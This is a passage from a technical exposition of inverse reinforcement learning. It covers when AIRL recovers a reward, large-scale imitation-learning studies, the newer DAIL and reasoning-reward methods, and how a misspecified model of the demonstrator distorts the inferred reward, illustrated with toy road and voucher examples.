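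AIRL does better because its formula contains the policy. At an ideal solution $D$ is again $1/2$, which now requires $\exp f=\pi(a\mid s)$. The policy has matched the demonstrator, so

$$f(s,a,s')=\log\pi^E(a\mid s).$$

For the toll road, $f$ is $\log 0.2=-1.61$, and for the free road it is $\log 0.8=-0.22$, a difference of −1.39. But this still doesn't distinguish disliking the toll from disliking where the toll road leads. As Kang points out, $f$ holds the same information as the demonstrator's action probabilities, which an ordinary classifier can estimate from the record without an adversarial game.

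### When AIRL recovers a reward

To recover a reward from $f$, AIRL has to divide $f$ correctly between $g$ and $h$. Kang proves that AIRL does this for a soft-optimal demonstrator if all of the following conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The reward part $g$ and the shaping part $h$ also depend only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Every state can come before and after some other state or itself. If we link any two states that can both follow the same state, these links connect all the states.
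- Training reaches the exact solution, with $f=\log\pi^E$ on every possible transition.

The recovered reward is then $g(s)=r(s)+(1-\gamma)c$ for some constant $c$. To prove this, let $g=r+\delta$ and $h=V+\Delta$, where $V$ is the soft-optimal value. The last condition gives $\delta(s)-\Delta(s)+\gamma\Delta(s')=0$ for every transition. If a state can lead to either of two others, $\Delta$ must be the same for both, and the links between states extend this equality to all of them. So $\Delta$ is a constant $c$, and $\delta=(1-\gamma)c$.

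The conditions fail for the cyclist who earns 1 for each step she stays in the valley, because her reward depends on her action. Her choices on the hilltop imply one value for the difference $h(\text{valley})-h(\text{hilltop})$, and her choices in the valley imply a larger one. No pair of state-only functions fits both, which is approximation error, so the discriminator never reaches $1/2$ everywhere. If the analyst lets $g$ also depend on the action, the fit becomes perfect, but then all three columns of her reward table fit equally well. If she had earned 1 for every step that began in the valley, whatever she did next, AIRL could have recovered her reward up to a constant.

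Random transitions cause two difficulties. First, if a driver turns towards a traffic light that is red or green by chance, $f$ generally takes different values in the two cases, although the probability that she makes the turn is the same in both. A 2024 variant of AIRL fixes this by replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value under a learned transition model. Second, Kang notes that the reward may remain ambiguous unless the transitions are varied enough that only a constant potential has the same expected next value under every action.

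The condition on links fails if, for example, morning states lead only to evening states and evening states lead only to morning ones. The rewards AIRL learns can then be off by one constant in every morning state and a different constant in every evening state. The commuter's behaviour can't show whether she prefers mornings, because she can't skip mornings or evenings.

An analyst can use the formula for $f$ to find out which problem she has by training a classifier on the demonstrations to estimate $\log\pi^E$ and comparing it with AIRL's $f$, averaging $f$ over next states if transitions are random. A large gap on well-sampled states means that the game hasn't reached its ideal solution, either because training failed or because $g$ and $h$ can't represent it. If $f$ is right but $g$ differs between runs by more than a constant, training has worked and the reward is ambiguous. Agreement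 between runs is weaker evidence that the reward is unambiguous, because the network or its starting weights may favour the same arbitrary reward in every run.

### Half a million agents

The largest experimental study of these methods is now dated, but it explains many later design choices. In 2021, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. Five tasks used simulated walking robots, and the rest used a simulated hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each agent learned from 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. Its score was the true reward it collected, averaged over training.

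Their results on the discriminator are consistent with the toy game, where a penalty on $y$ stopped the spiral. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to prevent overfitting in supervised learning, did about as well as a gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. None of these was needed on the four easiest robots. Without such a constraint inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that slow learning has the same effect as a penalty. They also warn that experiments that change one choice at a time can mislead, because the best setting for one choice often depends on another.

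Orsini and colleagues scored only imitation, which limits the study's use to someone who wants to recover a reward. AIRL's shaping term made little difference to the scores and its policy term lowered them, so an engineer tuning for performance would remove both. But Fu, Luo and Levine added these terms to make the reward transferable, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge.

The study's most troubling result is that the ranking of methods changed with the source of the demonstrations. Most experiments in the field use demonstrations from a trained agent, but for the door and hammer tasks Orsini and colleagues also had human demonstrations. AIRL's log-odds reward worked best with the synthetic demonstrations, while GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ worked best with the human ones. With human data, the discriminator also needed more regularisation and a smaller network, and it performed better without the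 actions as input.

Their suggested explanation is that people stopped when they thought the task was done, whereas the program always had to run for 200 steps, so it could not match the human record exactly. The divergence behind GAIL's reward stays finite for any mismatch, but the one behind AIRL's becomes infinite if the program visits a state that the demonstrator never visits. Two tasks are too few to show that this is the reason, and some of the hammer recordings may have been failed attempts. But the results are enough to cast doubt on claims of stability that rest on synthetic demonstrations alone.

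### Stabilisers since 2025

Human designers derived the older reward formulas from measures of divergence, which describe the destination and not the path to it. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a formula that trains well. They had a language model combine existing formulas into new ones, trained a policy with each and kept those whose behaviour came closest to the demonstrator's. After 200 candidates, all tested on a miniature version of the game Space Invaders, the winner was

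$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\text{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big],\qquad \ell=\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^\pi(s,a)}.$$

They call the resulting method DAIL. The table compares its reward with those of the older methods at several values of $\ell$, which is positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy. FAIRL is a variant of AIRL that minimises the divergence in the other direction.

| Reward | $\ell=-2$ | $\ell=-1$ | $\ell=0$ | $\ell=1$ | $\ell=2$ |
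|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| FAIRL | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | −2.72 | −14.78 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

During training, most of the policy's behaviour had $\ell$ between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, where it was close to random. At −2, GAIL's reward is 18 per cent of its reward for a perfect match, and DAIL's is less than 1 per cent. DAIL's reward also stays between 0 and 1, while FAIRL's penalties become extremely large. Saturation is therefore harmful only when the reward is flat where the policy needs guidance, and here the flat range covers behaviour that isn't worth refining.

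DAIL's return was 12.5 per cent higher than GAIL's on the game used for the search. DAIL also won clearly on two other miniature games, but its advantage on simulated robots was small, with a higher mean than AIRL and a slightly lower median. Its lead over GAIL depended on how the discriminator was regularised. DAIL scored 0.80 and GAIL 0.32 with spectral normalisation, but GAIL was ahead with no regulariser (0.85 against 0.80) and with an entropy bonus. Chirra and colleagues note that DAIL's formula corresponds to no valid divergence, so it has no convergence guarantee. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the formula gives all behaviour the same reward of 0.25, which reveals no more about the demonstrator's reward than GAIL does.

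In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) applied a form of AIRL to language models. The demonstrations are written solutions to arithmetic, medical and scientific questions, and the discriminator scores the tokens, or word fragments, of a solution. The discriminator can too easily distinguish the expert's solutions from the model's by their style. To prevent this, the researchers added the model's own solutions to the positive examples when the final answer agreed with the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the negative examples.

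Several other measures stabilise training. The discriminator trains for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn from it. The program compares each solution's average score with those of other solutions to the same question and divides the difference by their spread, so a drift in the overall level or scale of the reward has no effect. Standard clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update.

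Accuracy depended heavily on the density of the reward. One model with 7 billion parameters answered 85.8 per cent of arithmetic problems correctly when trained with a single score at the end of each solution, 78.8 per cent with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4 per cent with a score for every token. Training the same model to copy the expert solutions gave 70.1 per cent. Across nine pairs of models and datasets, the best version of the method beat copying in seven, and the single final score was the best version in seven. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failures to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which a dense reward passes on to the policy. They also saw the learned reward rise while answers did not improve. Discriminator accuracy near 50 per cent, which should indicate success in adversarial training, was a good sign only when the share of correct answers also rose.

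The rewards that trained policies badly still contained information about which answers were correct. When the model that had fallen to 38.4 per cent wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the program picked the one with the highest learned reward, accuracy rose to 55.7 per cent. The discriminator may have learned about correctness from its labels rather than from the expert's reasoning, because if the expert is usually right, checking a model's answer against the expert's is much the same as marking it.

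### The case for non-adversarial methods

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. They gave each method the same tuning budget on four simulated robots, and the table shows the average true reward over five runs. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. Moment matching rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations and penalises it for resembling its own past behaviour, using a fixed similarity formula instead of a discriminator.

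| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| Moment matching | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| Training on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |

The adversarial methods do badly in this comparison, but adversarial training isn't necessarily the cause. Two non-adversarial methods scored below −1,300 on HalfCheetah. Even with the true reward, the policy optimiser reached only half the demonstrator's score on Walker2D, so it limited every method that relied on it. Orsini and colleagues, with far more tuning and a different simulator, got excellent results from adversarial training on the same four kinds of robot. More recent comparisons are also mixed, and Chirra and colleagues cite work in which adversarial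 methods often match or beat newer non-adversarial ones.

The argument for non-adversarial methods is stronger when the goal is to recover a reward. At best, AIRL returns the demonstrator's log-probabilities, and turning these into a reward requires further assumptions. A likelihood method gets the same information from a more stable optimisation, and Trust Region Reward Optimization is designed to rule out harmful reward updates. Some non-adversarial methods can also learn from a fixed dataset, whereas standard GAIL and AIRL need new trajectories from the current policy in every training round.

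The reward remains ambiguous even without an adversary. IQ-Learn, a popular method from 2021, trains a single network for the action values $Q$ and calculates the reward from it. Kang shows that, apart from a penalty on large rewards, its objective is the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, and adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves that likelihood unchanged. The penalty then selects one of the equivalent rewards on a basis unrelated to the demonstrator.

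Adversarial training is still useful for imitation. A policy that only copies actions can drift into situations the demonstrator never met, where it has no examples to follow. Adversarial training trains the policy on its own behaviour, so it can learn to return to situations the demonstrations cover. It also works when the demonstrations record states but not actions.

### Good imitation without the reward

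A policy trained in one of these games can imitate well for reasons unrelated to the learned reward. On some tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a policy that survives longer scores better. GAIL's reward is always positive, which encourages survival whatever the discriminator has learned. Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the alternatives on such tasks, but the advantage disappeared when they changed the set-up so that the policy kept receiving learned rewards after an episode ended. Arulkumaran and Lillrank cite earlier work in which a constant reward beat a learned one on some tasks.

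The policy is also shaped by every reward the discriminator gave during training. In the toll example, GAIL's early rewards teach the policy to pay less often, but the final reward, which is the only one the analyst keeps, does not reflect this. To judge the final reward, she has to use it outside the adversarial training that produced it, for example by training a new policy on it. Fanconi and colleagues similarly used learned rewards to choose among solutions from a separately trained model. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations they tried, including those where the reward came from a different subject. This is better evidence about the reward than any imitation score, but it shows only that the reward favours correct answers, not that it matches the experts' goals.

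## Error from a wrong model of the demonstrator

The analyst at the voucher shop assumed a delay factor of 0.9 when the real one was 0.5, and this large error led her to mistake a customer's impatience for a low opinion of the better voucher. Better psychology might get her to 0.6 or even 0.51, but her model of a person will never be perfect. She therefore needs to know whether a slightly wrong behavioural model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues conclude from their theorems that it usually does, while Skalse and Abate conclude from theirs that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

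### A bound from curvature

In the voucher example, a more accurate model gives a more accurate answer. With unlimited data, the analyst infers that $x$ is 1 divided by the assumed delay factor, while its true value is 2.

| Assumed delay factor | Inferred x | Error | Policy divergence | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | 1.21 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.020 | 0.66 |
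| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.0050 | 0.38 |
| 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.039 | 0.00005 | 0.044 |

The last column applies Hong and colleagues' main theorem, on the assumption that $x$ lies between 0 and 3. The theorem requires strong log-concavity. For some constant $c>0$, every state and action, and any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the reward parameters,

$$\log\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid s)\le\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)-\frac c2\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

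In other words, if we plot the log-probability of an action against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. The inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ then satisfy

$$\mathbb E\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac2c\,D(\pi^E\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta^*}),$$

where $D$ is the policy divergence between the demonstrator and the model's prediction for the true reward $\theta^*$. The bound is linear in the divergence but limits the *squared* error, so the analyst has to cut the divergence to a hundredth to cut the permitted error to a tenth.

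The permitted error depends heavily on $c$, which is about 0.106 in the first row of the table. If the analyst allows $x$ to range from 0 to 10, $c$ falls to 0.00027 and the permitted error rises to 24, more than twice the width of the range. The customer is the same, but $c$ falls because the likelihood is nearly flat near $x=10$, where the model predicts "later" almost every time.

Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary situations. Suppose one road leads to both a café worth $\theta$ and a lake worth $10-\theta$, and a cyclist who takes it visits whichever she likes better. Another road leads to a park worth 6. As $\theta$ grows, she prefers the first road until $\theta$ reaches 4, then the park until it reaches 6, then the first road again. Her choice between the roads is the same at $\theta=2$ and $\theta=8$. Hong and colleagues give a grid version of this example and hypothesise that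 a weaker condition would be enough. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that nobody has shown whether it holds in typical problems.

### What the theorem calls the true reward

Hong and colleagues define $\theta^*$ as the best fit to the recorded dataset under the demonstrator's real behavioural rule. It therefore shares the sampling noise in the analyst's own fit, so the bound excludes statistical error. With 100 voucher choices and the correct delay factor, the bound is zero, but the squared distance between the analyst's estimate and the customer's real valuation averages about 0.16.

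The published proof has a second difficulty. One step compares the two behavioural rules at the inferred reward and treats the recorded actions as if the demonstrator had been pursuing that reward, although she was pursuing her own. With unlimited data, a shorter argument avoids both problems. Write $\bar\theta$ for the parameters with the lowest expected loss $L$ under the assumed model. Curvature gives the first inequality below. The second holds because $L(\theta^*)$ is $H(\pi^E)$ plus the policy divergence, while no model can have a loss below $H(\pi^E)$:

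$$\frac c2\lVert\bar\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le L(\theta^*)-L(\bar\theta)\le D(\pi^E\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta^*}).$$

This version requires curvature only in the average loss under the analyst's own model. The original condition applies to each state separately, so if the reward includes a weight on tolls, a single junction with no toll road nearby would violate it. The short argument covers misspecification and approximation error together, but the analyst has to add statistical and optimisation error separately.

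### False beliefs and short sight

Hong and colleagues work out the policy divergence for two common biases. In both cases the analyst assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, and the real one would be soft-optimal if the world were as she sees it. Suppose first that she has the wrong transition rule in mind. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between her believed next-state probabilities and the real ones, adding up the differences. Then

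$$D\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P .$$

One such bias is the illusion of control, in which people underestimate how much depends on chance. Hong and colleagues model it by raising the real probabilities to a power $n$ and rescaling them to sum to one. If a gate is closed 10 per cent of the time, a cyclist with $n=2$ believes it is closed 1.2 per cent of the time.

If she is short-sighted instead, with a discount factor $\gamma^E$ below the $\gamma$ that the analyst assumes, then

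$$D\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^E)}\,|\gamma-\gamma^E| .$$

For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this bound allows a divergence of 400. A model that guesses uniformly among four actions never has a divergence above 1.39. The two results show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but they are too loose to be used to estimate its size.

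The experiments are more informative about the size of the reward error. In three small grids, a demonstrator could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava in between and a 30 per cent chance of moving in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. A demonstrator who underestimated the chance of slipping headed for the goal too readily, and a short-sighted one stopped too often at the waypoint. Hong and colleagues computed the visit frequencies exactly, so there was no sampling noise. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the policy divergence and stayed small when the divergence was small. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, for example, the same false belief caused more reward error than in the others and also changed behaviour more.

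They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and the biased demonstrators misjudged the engines' power or had not finished training.

For a test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the learner's model of the players in steps, from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation policy. The error in the inferred pad location fell as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

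This supports the optimistic view for problems like these, in which the learner infers one number from a known range. The human test is also less demanding than it sounds. Its models move in a straight line towards the demonstrator's own policy, which is the last model, so the error has to disappear by the end. A psychologist improving a theory of human planning can't follow such a line, and could fix one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it.

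### A bias built around the data

Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result for continuous actions, such as a cyclist's choice of speed. For example, the record might contain one ride at 20 kilometres an hour. Under the analyst's model, this is evidence that the cyclist likes to go fast. But the cyclist could be someone who likes to go slowly and also has an odd fondness for speeds extremely close to 20. Her probability density then has a tall spike at 20, making it her single most likely speed, but the spike is so narrow that she almost never rides at it. Her policy is therefore nearly the same as the one the analyst's model predicts for a slow rider.

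For any dataset and any assumed model, the general proof constructs a demonstrator by putting a spike on every recorded action. The demonstrator's policy is as close as we like to the model's in every state and for every reward, but its true parameters are far from the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. That can't be right in general, because if the estimate is in the middle of a one-dimensional range, the error is at most half the range, and the squared error is at most a quarter of the largest squared distance. The construction does allow an error of about half the range.

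They call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice. Most of the error is also statistical rather than due to misspecification, because it comes from an extraordinarily unlucky sample. Every recorded speed has to fall on a spike to mislead the analyst, and the cyclist would hardly ever produce such a dataset. If we watched her for longer, we would mostly see slow rides, and the estimate would move towards the truth unless the likelihood was flat.

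### Guarantees that hold for every reward

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a stronger guarantee. The assumed model of the demonstrator is robust to the real one if it meets three conditions. Whatever the true reward is, every reward that the analyst could infer with unlimited data must be equivalent to it. The same must hold when the demonstrator follows the assumed model. The assumed model must also be able to produce every policy the demonstrator might have.

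They use two meanings of "equivalent", and the table shows which demonstrators each common model can tolerate.

| Assumed model | Inferred reward has the right optimal policies | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No other demonstrator | No demonstrator |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational with any β |
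| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Soft-optimal with any weight on the entropy bonus |

The Boltzmann model does well in the middle column. It always assigns the highest inferred value to the actions that a person takes most often in a state. If those are the best actions, the analyst finds them even when the person's mistakes follow quite different odds from the model's. Soft-optimal demonstrators don't meet this condition, because at the junction with eleven roads home they mostly turn right even when the left-hand road is better by 1.

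If a single $\beta$ applies to all of the demonstrator's choices, getting its value wrong is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. But a driver who chooses carefully on weekdays and carelessly at weekends will seem to care less about tolls at weekends, and the inferred reward can then rank options wrongly.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate replace equivalence between rewards with a distance. A model is $\epsilon$-robust to a demonstrator if the reward inferred from the demonstrator's behaviour is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one. They mostly use the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. The Boltzmann and soft-optimal models are $\epsilon$-robust to a demonstrator if and only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model says, but for a reward within $\epsilon$ of their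 own.

### Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics

Even a small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that if a behavioural model is invariant to potential shaping, as the three common ones are, and its discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, then it isn't $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next. In the worst case, a constant reward, which contains no information about the demonstrator's preferences, would be no further from the true reward than the inferred one.

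This is consistent with the voucher table, where a delay factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 moved the estimate only from 2 to 1.96, because the table had only one unknown. Suppose the shop also gives the customer a small gift when she picks "later". The gift is worth nothing to her, but the analyst doesn't know that. With a delay factor of 0.51, the analyst can conclude only that the value of the gift plus 0.51 times the value of the voucher is 1.

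| Gift | Better voucher | Total at 0.51 | Total at the real factor, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.98 |
| −50 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 52 | −100 | 1 | 2 |
| −509 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

All four rows fit the customer's choices perfectly under the analyst's model. With the real delay factor, "later" is clearly worse than the small voucher, which is worth 1, in the second row and clearly better in the third. The analyst could make the mistake as big as she liked by choosing a larger voucher value.

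The rows differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between now and later at a rate set by the discount factor. If that rate is wrong by 1 per cent, the error is 1 per cent of the amount moved, so it can be arbitrarily large if the amount has no limit.

An error in the transition rule does the same damage through redistribution. Suppose a gate on the hill road is closed 10 per cent of the time, but the analyst believes it is closed 20 per cent of the time. She can't distinguish a reward of zero from one that gives 10 when the gate is open and −40 when it is closed, since $0.8\times10-0.2\times40=0$. At the real frequency the second reward averages 5, and its negative, which fits equally well, averages −5. Limiting rewards to functions of state and action rules out this example. But under that limit, the potentials that cancel depend on the transition rule, so an error in the rule can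 still matter.

### People who hardly care

Skalse and Abate also consider small changes to the observed policy, whatever their cause. They show that a behavioural model is robust to all such changes if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They prove that no continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, has this property under the STARC distance. Any such model produces almost identical policies for some pair of rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders.

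The proof uses examples of people with very weak preferences. A Boltzmann-rational cyclist with $\beta=1$ who values the hill road at 0.01 more than the valley road takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it at 0.01 less takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. The STARC distance ignores scale, so it treats their rewards as complete opposites. Requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't help, because adding a large potential can make the reward larger without affecting behaviour.

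Skalse and Abate point out that the analyst usually estimates the policy from samples, and this estimate also differs slightly from the real policy. Their theorem therefore connects statistical error with misspecification. This cyclist's preference is so weak that either error can change the answer. A typical 95 per cent interval for her share of hill rides would include 50 per cent until the analyst had about 150,000 rides. More data would fix that problem. But if she also takes the valley road out of habit on one ride in a hundred, and the model ignores this, her share of hill rides falls to 49.75 per cent and the analyst infers the opposite preference at any sample size.

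The analyst can avoid the theorem by excluding weak preferences, considering only rewards whose canonical form, after removing shaping and redistribution, has a length between two fixed positive numbers. Under the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models, different canonical rewards give different policies. Because the set of these canonical rewards is closed and bounded, two policies can be very close only if their canonical rewards are close too. How close the policies must be depends on the problem, and it may be closer than any real model or sample can get.

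### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues' theorem is about one demonstrator with one true reward. Skalse and Abate want a single guarantee that holds for every true reward and every reward the analyst might infer, so a single pair that violates it rules it out. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis and suggest restricting it to a set of likely rewards. That can remove the counterexamples, though not always usefully. In the 2023 paper, they note that the discount problem disappears if only one transition has nonzero reward, but only because discounting then does not affect which policies are optimal.

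The two theories agree where they overlap. In the gift example, raising the voucher by 1 and lowering the gift by 0.51 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. The constant $c$ is then zero, and the bound, which contains $2/c$, allows any error. Strong log-concavity assumes that the reward class has no such directions.

They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance between parameters. By that measure the error for the cyclist with the habit is tiny, because her preference only moves from +0.01 to −0.01, but in STARC distance it is as large as possible. A wrong $\beta$ can produce a large Euclidean error and a small STARC distance. If the reward will be used to choose a route, STARC is the better measure of whether the advice is right, although someone who barely cares about the choice loses very little when the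 advice is wrong.

An analyst who fits three weights to trips in which all three matter is in the situation that Hong and colleagues describe. If she instead trains a network that can give any number to any transition, her situation is closer to the one Skalse and Abate describe. The fitting procedure then protects her by favouring some rewards over others that fit equally well. If the voucher analyst always picks the smallest numbers that fit, she gets 0.79 for the gift and 0.40 for the voucher. At the real delay factor these total 0.996, which is almost exactly right, though she has credited most of the value to a gift the customer doesn't want.

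A wrong discount factor can also cause error even after removing the ambiguity. The sick-leave estimates changed a great deal with the assumed discount factor, even though one reward was fixed at zero. The analyst can't use Hong and colleagues' bound to measure her error, because she can estimate the curvature of her own loss but not the policy divergence, which depends on the true reward.

### Options the demonstrator doesn't know about

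Some wrong models are not close to the truth in any sense. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies one kind, in which the analyst is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper shows that this mistake can have catastrophic consequences.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational cyclist with $\beta=1$ likes the hill and the main road equally, and would value the flat path by the river at 2 more than either. She has never heard of the path, so she splits her rides evenly between the other two routes. An analyst who assumes she knows about the path will interpret every ride as a rejection of it. If the analyst counts an option that never appears as if it had appeared once, the path's inferred value relative to the other routes is −6.2 after 1,000 rides and −10.8 after 100,000, so more data makes the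 error worse.

The error is much smaller if most cyclists know the path. The analyst infers 1.78 instead of 2 when 5 per cent of cyclists are unaware of it, and 0.26 when half are unaware.

Leaving out an option that the demonstrator did know about can do less harm. In a single Boltzmann choice, the odds between the hill and the main road don't depend on the other options, so an analyst whose map lacks the river path still compares those two correctly. This no longer holds in soft-optimal models when the missing option comes later. If the map leaves out some of the ten right-hand roads home, the analyst will attribute the drivers' right turns to a preference they don't have.

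### Biases that reveal more

A demonstrator's bias can also help the analyst if she models it correctly. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated demonstrators with many of the biases that psychologists have described. According to Hong and colleagues, it found that reward inference can be more accurate with an irrational demonstrator than with an optimal one if the analyst knows the kind of irrationality. Skalse and Abate report that it also found large errors when the model of the bias was wrong, and smaller ones as the model improved.

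For example, suppose the cyclist is choosing between a café worth 3 and a lake worth 4, and the analyst doesn't know the lake's value. A cyclist who plans perfectly and doesn't mind waiting goes to the lake from every starting point, which shows only that it is worth more than 3. A cyclist who discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step goes to the lake when it is up to two steps further away than the café, and to the café when the lake is three steps further. An analyst who knows her discount factor can conclude that the lake is worth between 3.70 and 4.12.

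Her impatience is informative because it makes her behaviour depend on how much better the lake is. For the same reason, a mistake about her impatience leads to a large error in the estimate of the lake's value. An analyst who thinks she discounts by 0.8 per step would put that value between 4.69 and 5.86, but the true value is far outside that range.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All the models so far assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout the record. But people who are new to a city or a film service are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees only the learner's actions, not the rewards she receives, and must keep an up-to-date estimate of what she wants.

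Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss per step, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find out what is best for this learner by predicting that her latest action is the best one. When there is only one state, if the learner's total regret after $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1+f(T)$. But they prove that no method can guarantee to recover the rewards themselves. For some no-regret learners, the observer's total error grows in proportion to $T$, so the average error does not shrink to zero. The same problem arises with optimal demonstrators.

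The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule from her current estimates, which converge to the truth. The observer can therefore recover the rewards, up to a normalisation, by matching the overall frequencies of the learner's actions. This method ignores the learning and relies on its influence fading over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture rates at which other measures of error shrink, but the conjecture is still open.

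How long an analyst must wait for an accurate estimate depends on the learner. Suppose a newcomer thinks two routes are equally good for her first 100 rides, then discovers that one has a reward higher by 2. She is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ throughout. An analyst who assumes she was fully informed from the start infers a reward difference of 0.80 after 200 rides, 1.68 after 1,000 and 1.96 after 10,000.

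This error shrinks as the record grows, so on a learning curve it would look like statistical error. But it shrinks only if the extra rides are later rides by the same person. If the analyst instead collects the first 100 rides of a million newcomers, she will get an extremely precise estimate of zero.

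## Why accurate prediction of behaviour does not certify the inferred reward

The analyst who collected the first 100 rides of a million newcomers could test her estimate on newcomers she had set aside, but the test would not reveal her error. Her estimate implies that the two routes are equally good, when one is better by 2. She therefore predicts an even split, and the newcomers she set aside do split their rides evenly.

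People who trust such a test usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The inferred reward accurately predicts choices that the analyst didn't use to fit it.
2. Only a nearly correct reward could predict those choices accurately.
3. Therefore, the inferred reward is nearly correct.

An analyst can check with held-out data whether an inferred reward predicts behaviour accurately. In supervised learning that would be enough, because the prediction is what we want to get right. When inferring rewards, we want the correct reward, and a wrong reward can also predict behaviour accurately.

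### A reward that fits every policy

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability in every state. It need not belong to someone who plans ahead, or who wants anything at all. Now define the reward

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

To find the soft-optimal policy for this reward, try $V(s)=0$ in every state. The soft-optimal equations become

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\cdot 0=\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

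$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0.$$

The guess is consistent and the equations have only one solution, so the soft-optimal policy is $\exp\{Q(s,a)-V(s)\}=\pi(a\mid s)$, the policy we started from. The transition rule and the discount factor multiply zero, so they can be anything. Cao and colleagues' formula for the compatible rewards gives this log-policy reward when $v=0$.

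An analyst who lets the reward be any function of state and action can therefore match any such demonstrator exactly while assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. Kang proves that, with unlimited data, the action values with the highest likelihood are exactly those that reproduce the demonstrator's policy. No model can predict held-out choices better than that policy does, and the log-policy reward predicts them equally well.

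Suppose a cyclist takes the main road nine times in ten out of habit, although she would enjoy the lane more. The log-policy reward is −0.11 for the main road and −2.30 for the lane. This reward predicts exactly how often she takes each route, but it implies that she prefers the main road by about 2.2. Held-out rides come from the same habit, so testing on them can't reveal the mistake.

Switching to a Boltzmann-rational model doesn't help. With the constant $\beta$, the reward

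$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

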